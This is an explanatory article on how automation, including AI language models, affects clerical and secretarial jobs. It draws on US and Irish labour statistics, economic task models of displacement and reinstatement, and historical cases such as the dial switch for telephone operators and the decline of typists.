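# Automation of clerical and secretarial work, and whether new jobs replace the old

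## Clerical work and what "enough replacement jobs" means

Clerical work is the record-keeping and front-desk work of organisations, such as typing, filing, scheduling, keeping accounts, processing forms and answering enquiries. Machines have been taking over parts of it for about a century, and AI systems that read and write ordinary language now do more of it. Products such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork can schedule, take notes and prepare documents, according to The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles*.

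People disagree about what clerical automation means for the workers, and much of the disagreement is over what counts as "enough" replacement jobs. Optimists point to earlier technologies, which eliminated whole occupations while total employment kept growing. Pessimists doubt that there will be enough new jobs, that they will come soon enough, or that a fifty-year-old bookkeeper could get one.

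American statistics group clerical occupations under "office and administrative support". The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes these workers as people who prepare and organise documents, track products and provide information to the public. The group includes postal workers and emergency call operators as well as secretaries and bookkeepers. It had 16.4 million people in 2025, according to the household survey tables in the BLS's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population 25 years and over*. About 1.9 million of them were couriers, mail carriers or shipping and inventory clerks, who spend much of the day moving things, so figures for the whole group overstate the number of people who work at desks.

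### One secretary's day

Secretaries come in four official kinds: executive, legal, medical and everyone else. The last kind is the largest and works in almost every sector. In schools, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* explains, secretaries often handle most of the communication among parents, students, teachers and administrators. A day in a school office might go like this:

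- A parent rings to say a child is ill. The secretary takes the message and enters the absence in a database.
- The post arrives. She opens it and passes each item to the right person.
- The head teacher wants to move a meeting, so she checks four calendars and confirms a new time.
- She types up the notes of yesterday's staff meeting and sends them round.
- She checks a teacher's letter to families for spelling and for the school's standard format.
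- The photocopier jams, and she arranges a repair.
- She adds up the staff's hours and submits the payroll.
- An angry father turns up without an appointment. She calms him down, works out what he wants and decides whether to interrupt the head.

The day is invented, but most of it comes from the thirty tasks listed in O*NET OnLine's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*, the US Department of Labor's profile of the job. A task is a unit of work within a job, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

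### Routine tasks, automation and exposure

A routine task follows rules that someone could write down as a program. Payroll is the clearest case, since pay is hours times rate, less deductions. Dealing with the angry father is far from routine, because nobody could write out the rules for it. Programmers never managed to write rules for summarising a discussion either, so older office software could not produce the meeting notes, but AI models learned to do it from examples. Whether a task is routine was a decent guide to what computers could take over until a few years ago, but it is now a worse one.

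Secretarial work may be repetitive and still involve discretion and frequent contact with outsiders. In the survey behind O*NET OnLine, 58% of secretaries said that repeating the same tasks was extremely important to the job, while 60% said they had a lot of freedom to set their own tasks, priorities and goals. The survey also found that 93% used the telephone every day. In 2025, 36.9% of general secretaries had to talk with outsiders every few minutes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and administrative assistants (except legal, medical, and executive)*.

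Automation means that a machine does a task a worker used to do, while augmentation means that a machine helps with a task the worker still does. Savage (2026), in *The CEO who vowed to ‘fire anyone who doesn’t use AI’*, gives an example of each. Deanna Danger, an executive assistant at Vanderbilt University, automated her note-taking in meetings by setting up two AI tools to do it. Stephanie Martinez, who assists the head of a software company, used AI to augment her work on a project to find customers who might write a good review. The AI sifted through all the customer messages and drafted the emails, while she continued to run the project herself.

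The line is blurry in practice. Danger lost a task but kept her job, and she can now take part in the meetings she used to transcribe, so to her employer the same change looks like help for a worker. Both women hold fairly senior posts and like the technology, so their experience is weak evidence about data entry keyers, who have far fewer tasks left once a machine does the typing. Jeff Strohl, who directs Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, told The Irish Times that when AI threatens some of the tasks in a job, being able to do more than one thing gives the worker some resilience.

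Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could help with five of the eight items in the school secretary's day (the absence record, the calendar, the notes, the letter and the payroll), her exposure would be about 60%. But those five tasks might fill only two hours, with visitors and interruptions taking up the rest. The measure also counts tasks that AI would only speed up, and it doesn't account for whether the school will buy the software or trust it with children's records, so it isn't a forecast of job loss. *Administrative and Secretarial*, from Ireland's further education and skills agency, SOLAS, classed a third of the country's administrative and secretarial workers as highly exposed to generative AI, and linked high exposure to jobs with little variety in their tasks. Employment in the group still grew between 2019 and 2025, though more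 slowly than average.

Whether saved time leads to lost jobs depends partly on how an employer can divide the remaining work. If AI saves each of five secretaries a fifth of the week, four can do the same work and the company may drop a post. A school with only one secretary can't do this, although it could cut her hours. Tasks can also move to other staff, including managers, when technology makes them easier without automating them completely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that technology lets staff prepare their own documents, that many managers now do things their secretaries used to do, and that many executive secretaries support more than one manager.

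### How many people do this work, and what it pays

The largest clerical occupations each had roughly one to three million jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*, which also gives their pay. The shares of women and of older workers in the table come from the household survey.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 (millions) | Median annual pay, 2025 | Women | Aged 55 or over |
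|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2.67 | $44,770 | 65% | 18% |
| General office clerks | 2.60 | $45,010 | 81% | 26% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 1.89 | $47,540 | 92% | 34% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.53 | $50,670 | 83% | 40% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 0.95 | $38,010 | 90% | 21% |
| Bank tellers | 0.34 | $43,030 | 77% | 18% |
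| Data entry keyers | 0.13 | $41,340 | 70% | 24% |
| All occupations | 170.28 | $50,980 | 47% | 23% |

The job counts are less reliable than they look. The Bureau of Labor Statistics household survey, which counts people rather than jobs, found fewer general office clerks (1.44 million) but more receptionists (1.25 million). People holding two jobs cannot explain differences in opposite directions. Employers and workers probably give different titles to the same mix of phone calls, forms and filing. A fall of a few per cent in one clerical occupation may therefore partly reflect a change in job titles.

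Economists often call this work intermediate, because it sits between manual and professional work in pay and schooling. The pay data roughly fit that ordering. Hand packers earned a median of $36,280 in 2025 and food preparation workers $35,320, while network and computer systems administrators earned $99,130. Most clerical medians fall between $38,000 and $51,000. But clerical and manual pay overlap considerably. Receptionists earn little more than packers, and operators of computer-controlled machine tools, at $50,690, earn as much as bookkeeping clerks. The median for the whole clerical group, $47,450, is about 7% below the median for all jobs. Executive secretaries earned well above the other clerical workers, with a median of $74,260 in May 2024.

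Clerical work ranks toward the bottom of the middle tier of jobs in the schooling it requires. Clerical workers usually need a high school diploma, with some college for bookkeeping clerks, but typically not a bachelor's degree. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that in 2024 employers wanted a diploma for 79.7% of general secretaries and previous work experience for 68.2%. Training on the job usually lasts a few weeks. O*NET OnLine puts the occupation in its lowest band of preparation, with dishwashers and security guards. Better-paid office work often requires a qualification that someone who loses a clerical job does not have, and many of the jobs that require none pay less.

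Women hold 70.5% of clerical jobs in the United States. In 2025, 15.1% of working women and 5.6% of working men had clerical jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 1968, almost one in three working women had one, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank.

Only some clerical occupations fit the common picture of an ageing workforce. A quarter of all clerical workers are 55 or over, barely more than in the workforce at large. The median age is 47.9 for secretaries and 49.8 for bookkeeping clerks, but only 30.6 for tellers. Automating bookkeeping would therefore mostly affect people in the last third of their careers, while automating tellers' work would mostly affect people near the start.

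Clerical work looks similar in other rich countries where the numbers are comparable. In Ireland, SOLAS's *Administrative & Secretarial Occupations* counted 202,400 people in this work in 2023, or 8.0% of the workforce. Women made up 71% of government administrators and 80% of the large category of other administrators. Irish clerical workers often have more education than an American employer would ask for. Among government administrators, 59% had been through higher education, as had 49% of the other administrators. In the European Union, Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, counted about 8.5 million office clerks in 2022, just over 4% of employment. That is less than half the American share, but the European category is narrower, so we can't infer much from the gap about how offices differ. Women held 65.8% of clerical support jobs in the EU in late 2023, according to Eurostat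 data reported by Eunews (2024).

### Four questions inside one

The number of American secretaries has been falling for decades, and the BLS expects clerical employment as a whole to shrink by 2035. Whether the economy will supply "enough" replacement jobs is four separate questions, which can have different answers.

1. Are there as many new jobs as lost ones?
2. Do they come in time?
3. Can the displaced workers get them?
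4. Do they pay as well?

Employment statistics can more or less show how many jobs have been lost and created, but it is easy to count the wrong thing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 1.7 million openings a year in clerical occupations even as the group shrinks, because employers replace many of the people who retire or move to other work. These openings are in existing jobs, so they don't add to total employment. Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. Because 40% of bookkeeping clerks are 55 or over, firms could remove many posts by not refilling them, and the people who lose out would be younger workers who never got hired. The cause of new jobs also matters. If hospitals take on more staff because the population is ageing, those jobs may suit a former typist just as well, but they don't support the claim that automation itself creates replacement work.

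A slow arrival of new work does limited harm if clerical jobs disappear only as fast as workers retire, but a great deal if they disappear within a few years. A delay that is short in economic history can also last the rest of a career. The median secretary is nearly 48, and will be about 63 when an industry that needs fifteen years to grow is hiring in large numbers. The main evidence on timing is the record of earlier technologies, but looking only at whether total employment eventually recovered can miss a bad decade for workers.

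National job totals are least useful for judging whether displaced clerical workers can get the new jobs. If a thousand jobs are lost and a thousand gained, the new ones may go to different people, in different towns and with different schooling, and only studies that follow individual workers can show whether this happens. A general secretary may need just a few months to learn the terminology to become a medical secretary, and healthcare is growing. Other moves take longer. The recruiter Jennifer Maffei told The Irish Times that some former legal assistants have come back as paralegals, a job that typically requires a two-year associate's degree. She also has to tell clients with long careers that employers now consider them under-skilled. Allison Elias of the Darden School of Business traces part of the barrier to the decades when employers expected women to leave when they married and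 gave them limited administrative work, with almost no way to move into management.

A displaced secretary's pay can rise or fall depending on her next occupation. Childcare workers earned a median of $34,980 in 2025, about a quarter less than general secretaries. Paralegals earned a median of $61,010 in 2024, nearly a third more than general secretaries did that year. Kelly Norton, an executive assistant in Las Vegas who once had a six-figure salary, was applying for ten jobs a day and finding that most offered half of what she used to earn. Hers is only one case, and she was at the top of the clerical pay range, where workers have the most to lose. A secretary who retrains as a paralegal would probably earn less than $61,010 for some years, because she starts as a beginner and the median includes people with long experience.

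## How automation removes and creates jobs in economic theory

Office computers took over bookkeepers' arithmetic decades before any machine could hold a conversation as a receptionist does. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) bases a theory on that difference, and much of the later economics of automation starts from it. In this theory, computers replace workers in "routine" tasks but make them more productive in nonroutine ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems or managing people, because that work draws on information that computers supply cheaply.

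The core of their model is one equation:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Output Q requires both routine and nonroutine work. People do all the nonroutine work (N), but either people (R) or computers (C) can do the routine work, and β is the weight of nonroutine work. Because the formula adds R and C together, no employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs for the same result. When computers get cheaper, pay for routine work falls too. Firms then use more routine processing than before, but they get it from computers. Workers who can switch move to nonroutine tasks, where pay has risen relative to routine work.

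Clerical jobs involved a lot of routine work and were near the middle of the pay scale. The theory therefore predicts that clerical work will shrink, professional and managerial work will grow, and there will be little direct effect on manual jobs that are hard to program, such as driving through city traffic.

American data up to 1998 fit the theory. Autor and colleagues scored jobs by the tasks they involved, setting the 1960 average for each kind of task at 50. The score for routine mental work rose in the 1960s, then fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998. Over the same period, the score for directing and dealing with people rose by 11.5 points. Industries that relied most on routine work in 1960 also adopted computers faster, although that reliance explained only about a tenth of the differences in adoption between industries.

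Language models learn from examples rather than written rules, which undermines the theory's line between routine and nonroutine tasks but not its claim that machines replace workers in some tasks and help them in others. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used reading a scrawled cheque as an example of a nonroutine task, and wrote that tasks demanding flexibility and complex communication "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, describe a counterexample from their own research. They needed to sort written descriptions of job tasks into abstract, routine and manual ones, a clerical job that no one could reduce to rules. They gave it to the language model GPT-4.1, checked 100 of its answers by hand and agreed with 89.

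### The task model

A theory for AI has to work whatever the reason a machine can do a task. The usual choice is the model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used to study the American labour market. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Put all the tasks the economy needs on a line. At the left end are those at which machines are best compared with people, and at the right end those at which people have the greatest advantage.
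2. Mark a cut-off, I. Machines do every task to the left of I, and people do every task to the right, up to the newest task, N.
3. Automation moves I to the right.
4. The invention of new tasks moves N to the right, and the oldest tasks drop off the left end, so the line keeps a length of one.

If buyers spend the same amount on every task, the labour share (the part of national income paid to workers) is N − I, the length of the range of tasks done by people. Workers' total pay is that share times national income.

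Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, so wages are 60% of income. If software takes over six of their tasks, the labour share drops to 54%. With income unchanged, total pay would fall by a tenth, which economists call the displacement effect. But the software does the six tasks more cheaply, so the economy produces more, and some of the extra income goes to people doing the remaining 54 tasks, which is called the productivity effect. Total pay still falls if income grows by less than about 11%, because 54% of 111 is roughly 60.

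Whether income grows that much depends on how much cheaper the software is:

- If it does the six tasks for 30% less than people did, income rises by about 2% and total pay falls by about 8%.
- If it does them for a tenth of the old cost, income rises by about 15% and total pay rises by about 3%.
- The break-even point is at about 17% of the old cost.

A small step of automation reduces labour demand exactly when ln(h/m) < 1/(N − I), where h is the cost of using a person for the task at the cut-off and m is the cost of using a machine. The left side is the productivity effect and the right side is the displacement effect.

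Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just cheap enough for firms to adopt. It displaces as many people as a better machine would but saves too little money to create much demand for workers elsewhere, so it is worse for workers as a whole. A telephone menu that replaces a receptionist may be an example, particularly if callers end up doing part of the receptionist's work themselves. A better machine would not necessarily help the receptionist, however, because it would take over the same tasks and the extra demand it created might be for nurses or electricians.

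These figures also assume a fixed number of workers and machines. If investors build more machines, wages can recover, because more machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Much of the disagreement about advanced AI is about how fast that happens.

New tasks done by people always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour, without any such condition, as Acemoglu and Restrepo show. This is the reinstatement effect. If six new tasks appear and people do them, the human stretch is back at 60. Keeping a school's website up to date, for example, is a task that no secretary had in 1980. Cheap labour gives firms some reason to invent tasks for people, but nothing in this simple version ensures that new tasks appear as fast as old ones disappear. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that reinstatement in the United States had weakened in the decades before 2019.

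### A hundred clerks and a cheaper document

Automation's effect on the number of jobs in a single occupation depends largely on how much more of its work customers buy when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand measures this. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%.

Take an office where 100 clerks prepare documents for paying clients, and suppose AI halves the labour that each document needs. Start with the assumptions most favourable to the clerks. Their pay is the only cost of a document, the AI is free, wages and hours stay the same, and competition forces the office to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls by half. If the elasticity is the same at every price, sales multiply by 2 to the power of the elasticity, and each document needs half the work:

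Clerks employed = 100 × ½ × 2^elasticity

The last column of the table is based on the less favourable assumption that clerks' pay makes up only half the price of a document. The other half covers rent, equipment and managers and does not change, so the price falls by only a quarter.

| Price elasticity | Rise in documents sold if the price halves | Clerks employed if the price halves | Clerks employed if the price falls by a quarter |
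|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100% | 100 | 67 |
| 2 | 300% | 200 | 89 |

The often-cited rule that automation adds jobs when the price elasticity of demand is above 1 holds only if the price falls by the same proportion as the labour needed per task. If automation halves that labour in an office of 100 clerks but the price falls by only a quarter, the office needs an elasticity of about 2.4 to keep all its clerks. If it faces little competition and keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't change and it employs 50 clerks, whatever the elasticity.

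Companies do much of their clerical work for their own use, not for sale. A company with 200 staff needs 200 payslips a month and won't produce more because they have become cheaper. The price elasticity of its demand for payslips is close to zero, so halving the work each one takes would roughly halve the payroll team. Demand for meeting notes could grow, since many meetings go unrecorded only because nobody has the time. But higher demand preserves jobs only while each document still needs some human work. If AI writes the notes from start to finish, a company can take notes at ten times as many meetings without employing anyone to do it.

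### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

The elasticity example treats clerks as interchangeable and their pay as fixed. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that the effect on wages and employment also depends on a job's internal structure. It draws on "Expertise", in which Autor and Thompson compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed over the same forty years.

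| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did many routine tasks, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. A theory based only on how many tasks computers could take over would predict similar results for the two occupations. These figures come from census data on people, so they don't match employers' counts of jobs.

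Autor and Thompson explain that computers took over the easier part of accounting clerks' work and the harder part of inventory clerks' work. Accounting clerks stopped doing basic bookkeeping and were left with problems that require training, such as working out why two sets of figures disagree. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and pay rose. Inventory clerks used to compute prices and check stock against specifications. Software took over those tasks and left them counting, weighing and stocking, which almost anyone can do. More people could then do the job, and competition pushed pay down.

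The model behind this assumes that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that a machine doesn't do. It also assumes that workers can be ranked on a single scale of skill, so that experts can do novices' tasks but not the reverse. A hard task therefore keeps less skilled workers out of a job, and automating it removes that barrier.

The study tested this idea on 303 occupations. It estimated how much expertise each task requires from the wording of official job descriptions, on the theory that describing specialised tasks takes uncommon words that belong to one field. It then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had gone and which were new. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computer systems.

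The results were consistent with the model. If an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation (a standard deviation is the typical spread between occupations), its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%. Separately from expertise, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them.

Expertise in clerical work as a whole rose faster than in any of the other eleven groups of occupations, yet pay grew by about 4% a decade, compared with 6% for all workers. Clerical work's share of employment also fell by about 7% a decade. If the general estimate applied to clerical work, the measured gain in expertise, 0.03 standard deviations a decade, would account for less than two of those seven points. Something else was also reducing clerical employment, and the loss of tasks itself is an obvious candidate.

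The test is also weakest for the jobs that machines took over most completely. The analysis of routine-task removal had to exclude typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because every task listed for these jobs was routine and there would have been nothing left to measure. It found a clear effect on employment only after dropping four more occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators and office machine operators. The theory assumes that some human part of the job survives, so it applies poorly to a data entry keyer whose whole job is automated.

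The accounting clerks' job losses have another possible explanation. Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, but they acknowledge that demand for bookkeeping may have become saturated. In that case, the clerks would have lost jobs for the same reason as workers in the office with an elasticity of 0.5. Autor and Thompson also couldn't separate a rise in pay for the same kind of worker from a change in who holds the job. A bookkeeper who lost her job in 1995 is not in the 2018 average of $18.17, so the pay rise doesn't show that everyone who was a bookkeeper in 1980 benefited. Their later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), describes the occupation as having become "more selective".

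AI could raise or lower the skill a school secretary's job requires. If it only fills in forms, she spends more of her day on work that needs judgement, and the job becomes harder to enter. If it also drafts the letters, checks the payroll and plans the calendar, she is left mostly with the front desk. Autor and Thompson count greeting customers among the generic tasks that any worker can do, so their model would predict lower pay and more applicants. A head teacher who has seen a receptionist handle an angry parent badly might disagree that any worker can do this.

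### The lump of labour

Many economists respond to fears of mass job loss by pointing to the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is permanently lost to people. The amount of work is not fixed, because people who save money on one thing spend it on another.

At an elasticity of 0.5, with the price cut in half, the office keeps 71 of its 100 clerks. Its clients buy 41% more documents at half the price, so they spend 71% of what they used to. The 29% they save equals the pay of the 29 clerks who have gone. If they spend it on restaurant meals and physiotherapy, and if all of that money becomes wages at the clerks' old rate, 29 jobs appear in those trades. At an elasticity of 2, the office hires 100 more clerks, and clients pay for them by spending less elsewhere. A forecast that counts only the office's jobs would be wrong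 about total employment in both cases.

The lump-of-labour reply is a good argument against the claim that automation must cause permanent mass unemployment, but a much weaker reason to expect that displaced clerks will be all right. The clients have to spend the money they save, and in a recession they may pay off debts instead. If they spend it on rent or software, less of it goes to workers, and it pays for far fewer than 29 jobs at the old wage. Economists would reply that wages then fall until employers want to hire everyone who is looking for work. That may be true, but the jobs would pay less. The 29 clerks are also not trained for new jobs such as physiotherapy. Of the four questions about replacement jobs, the reply mainly answers the one about numbers and leaves timing, access and pay unsettled.

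It also assumes that when people buy something new, a person will be the cheapest way to provide it.

### When machines can do the new tasks too

If AI can do each new task as soon as it appears, the cut-off I moves right at least as fast as N, and the reinstatement effect disappears. Worrying about this doesn't commit the lump-of-labour fallacy, because there could be endless work to do and still little reason to pay people well to do it.

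*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task humans can. The model ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines become able to perform increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and automation proceeds slowly enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. Wages collapse if there is a limit and machines reach it. They can also fall well before that point if automation frees workers faster than investment creates the capital to employ them.

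In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025), who developed the task model with Acemoglu, reaches a less drastic conclusion about wages. He assumes that computing power can eventually replicate any human work at some finite cost, and that its supply keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck. He suggests that supplementary work may include hospitality, design and customer support.

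In the long run AI does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. Pay then can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. If an hour of customer support took $15 of computing, no employer would pay a person more than $15 for it. This limit stays above zero because computing power always has other valuable uses. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it for less than the machine would cost, so workers would keep these jobs without their wages rising.

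Workers' share of national income meanwhile falls towards zero, even though their total pay doesn't have to fall. If national income grew from 100 to 1,000 while total wages rose from 60 to 70, workers' share would drop from 60% to 7%. Almost all the rest would go to the owners of computing power.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage can preserve human specialisation only in work that the economy could grow without. Comparative advantage is the principle that two countries gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Applied to AI, it offers the hope that people would always keep the tasks at which AI's lead is smallest. But if only people did a bottleneck task, the AI side of the economy would grow every year while the human side stayed the same size. Growth would then stall on that task until it became worthwhile to use computing power for it too.

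His own hopeful result is that total wages end up no lower than in an economy without AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone with no AI and produced things the old way, they would earn at least the old wage, so a competitive AI economy can't be paying such a group less.

In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, and that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might still make workers worse off. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the market value of what they produce if AI's owners gained overwhelming political power. Restrepo concedes that the zone argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI firms for land and energy, though he expects AI to expand the supply of both. Korinek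 and Suh are less optimistic and warn that scarce resources of this kind could worsen a fall in wages. Restrepo's result also concerns the sum of all wages, so clerks could lose even if gains for other workers, such as electricians, raised the total.

Another answer is that full automation may be a long way off, or may never cover everything. Thompson and colleagues note that spectators watch athletes because the athletes are human. Some callers may likewise prefer a human receptionist, but they probably don't mind whether a human updates the database. The reply also cites an estimate for tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that human labour would in many cases stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This offers office workers little reassurance, because a vision system often has to be built for one workplace, while the same language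 model can draft letters for thousands of offices. Thompson and colleagues also warn that improvements in chips have slowed, but by their own figures, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

In Restrepo's model, how suddenly wages change depends on what is holding automation back. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, employment in it drops as soon as someone finds a method, and a group of workers' pay drops when the last task they can do is automated. Clerical work looks closer to the sudden case, since the computing needed to draft a letter costs very little compared with a clerk's wage. The model leaves out the delays while firms buy the software, reorganise the office and learn to trust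 the results.

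## What happened to telephone operators, typists, bank tellers and bookkeepers

Firms can take decades to automate a job after someone invents a machine for it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the automatic telephone switch to the 1880s. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began installing it in the late 1910s and finished in 1978. Typists, bank tellers and bookkeepers also worked alongside new machines for years, and the number of people in these jobs rose for much of that time.

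*Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) adjusts four American censuses to a common set of job definitions. The table gives its counts in thousands. It omits the 1950 figure for typists, which is too low to be credible, probably because the census categories changed.

| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 363 | 374 | 434 | 315 |
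| Stenographers | 429 | 283 | 136 | 92 |
| Typists | – | 548 | 1,042 | 800 |
| Secretaries | 1,006 | 1,539 | 2,876 | 4,058 |
| Bank tellers | 67 | 139 | 265 | 476 |
| Bookkeepers | 744 | 973 | 1,633 | 1,804 |
| Keypunch operators | 75 | 169 | 290 | 382 |

### Telephone operators

An operator connected a call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Each new subscriber could be called by all the others, so the operators' work grew faster than the network, and AT&T's costs grew with it. Once telephones had dials, a machine at the exchange could make the connection instead.

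In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. Because turnover ran as high as 40% a year, a much larger share held the job at some point, including almost one in seven of those born around 1900. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so this history is almost entirely about white women.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could study the change closely because AT&T's regional companies switched different cities at different times. The final step, moving the wires from the switchboards to the machines, took only a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated it in each city using company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939.

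Between the 1920 and 1930 censuses, Lawrence and Lowell went through the same national trends, such as more girls finishing high school, but only Lawrence got dial telephones. Subtracting the change in Lowell from the change in Lawrence should therefore isolate the effect of the dial. The study's main analysis makes the same comparison between 261 smaller cities that switched to dial by 1940 and nearly 2,600 that did not.

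AT&T tended to switch larger cities over first, so Feigenbaum and Gross adjusted for population. They also checked that young women's employment had followed similar paths in the cities they compared before the switch. The comparison could still mislead if AT&T had picked cities where hiring was about to boom, but adjusting for each city's expected job growth didn't change the results.

After a city made the switch, the number of young women working there as operators fell at once by 50% to 80%. People still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but this work was more complex and went mainly to older, experienced operators.

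To find out what happened to women already in the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them again ten years later, which is hard because most women changed their names when they married. They used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked many of the records, and followed about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and used working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods as a further check. Ten years on:

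- Women whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators, which cut the usual rate of staying in the job by about a third.
- Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any paid work. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain.
- Those still working were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less.
- Few had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards.

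These averages are modest partly because many women of that generation left paid work anyway. Only 41% of all the women in the sample, including those who were not operators, still had a paid job ten years later. The damage fell mostly on women who would have made a career of operating.

An earlier survey by the US Women's Bureau covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had jobs in other industries, including ten in shops and eight in offices. The other 27 had no job. Many of those who found work did so after a period of unemployment and earned less than before.

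Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. The share of women aged 16 to 25 in paid work hardly changed, although the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out an equally large fall in overall employment only at slightly above the 10% significance level, which is weaker evidence than economists usually ask for. But they also had data on which occupations grew, and the table shows the change in each occupation's share of working young women, in percentage points.

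| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Women in their early twenties went into office and restaurant work in similar numbers, and the typical pay of their occupations held steady. Teenagers went mostly into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2%. The next generation therefore found replacement jobs, but the youngest workers got somewhat worse ones.

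Feigenbaum and Gross think the new jobs appeared because employers found new uses for workers who had become available, which is the reinstatement effect. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed such workers in that city before. They suggest, for example, that a doctor may have wanted a stenographer for years but couldn't hire one because the telephone company was competing for the same workers. The new jobs did not come from cheaper calls, since AT&T usually raised its rates when it switched a city to dialling. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so the productivity effect was tiny.

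This recovery depended on the local economy. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the switch. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign of lower wages, but their wage data were too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

National totals show little of this. The number of American operators grew in the 1960s, about half a century after AT&T began to automate. The telephone network kept growing, and hotels, hospitals and large firms had begun to hire operators for their own switchboards. An operator in Lawrence could lose her job in 1924 even though the number of operators nationwide rose from about 140,000 to 205,000 that decade.

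### Typists and secretaries

In the middle of the twentieth century, a stenographer took down a manager's words in shorthand and typed them up. Large organisations also had typing pools, rooms of typists who typed up other employees' drafts and recordings. Better dictation machines made shorthand less necessary, and the number of stenographers fell by almost four-fifths between 1950 and 1980. Hunt and Hunt caution that part of this decline was a change of job title. Someone who transcribed recordings in a "word processing center" did much the same job as a stenographer under a different title.

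Word processors spread through offices in the 1970s. They stored text, so a typist could correct one line without retyping the page. The number of typists fell by almost a quarter in that decade, but the country gained nearly 1.2 million secretaries. Typing was only part of a secretary's job, and growing organisations still needed people to answer telephones and arrange meetings.

With personal computers, managers could write and correct their own letters on screen instead of giving drafts to a typist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 40,400 jobs for word processors and typists in 2025, about 4% of the number of typists in 1970, although the sources for the two years count somewhat differently.

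Secretarial employment declined later. It was still growing in the early 1980s, although Hunt and Hunt noted that growth had slowed dramatically. Savage reports from the household survey that about 3.5 million Americans worked as secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004, but only 2.1 million did twenty years later. Emily Rolen, an economist at the BLS, told her that productivity-enhancing technologies had been limiting demand for office workers. Savage mentions word processing, scheduling apps and speech-to-text transcription. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work* similarly describes calendar and office management systems taking over appointment setting and travel arrangements, two tasks that employers had traditionally hired secretaries to do.

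The drop from 3.5 to 2.1 million is 40%, or about 2.5% a year. Employers could have made much of that reduction without layoffs, by not replacing people who left. But the totals don't show what happened to individual workers, and a steady national decline may include many sudden layoffs at particular firms. Some of the drop may also be due to changes in job titles.

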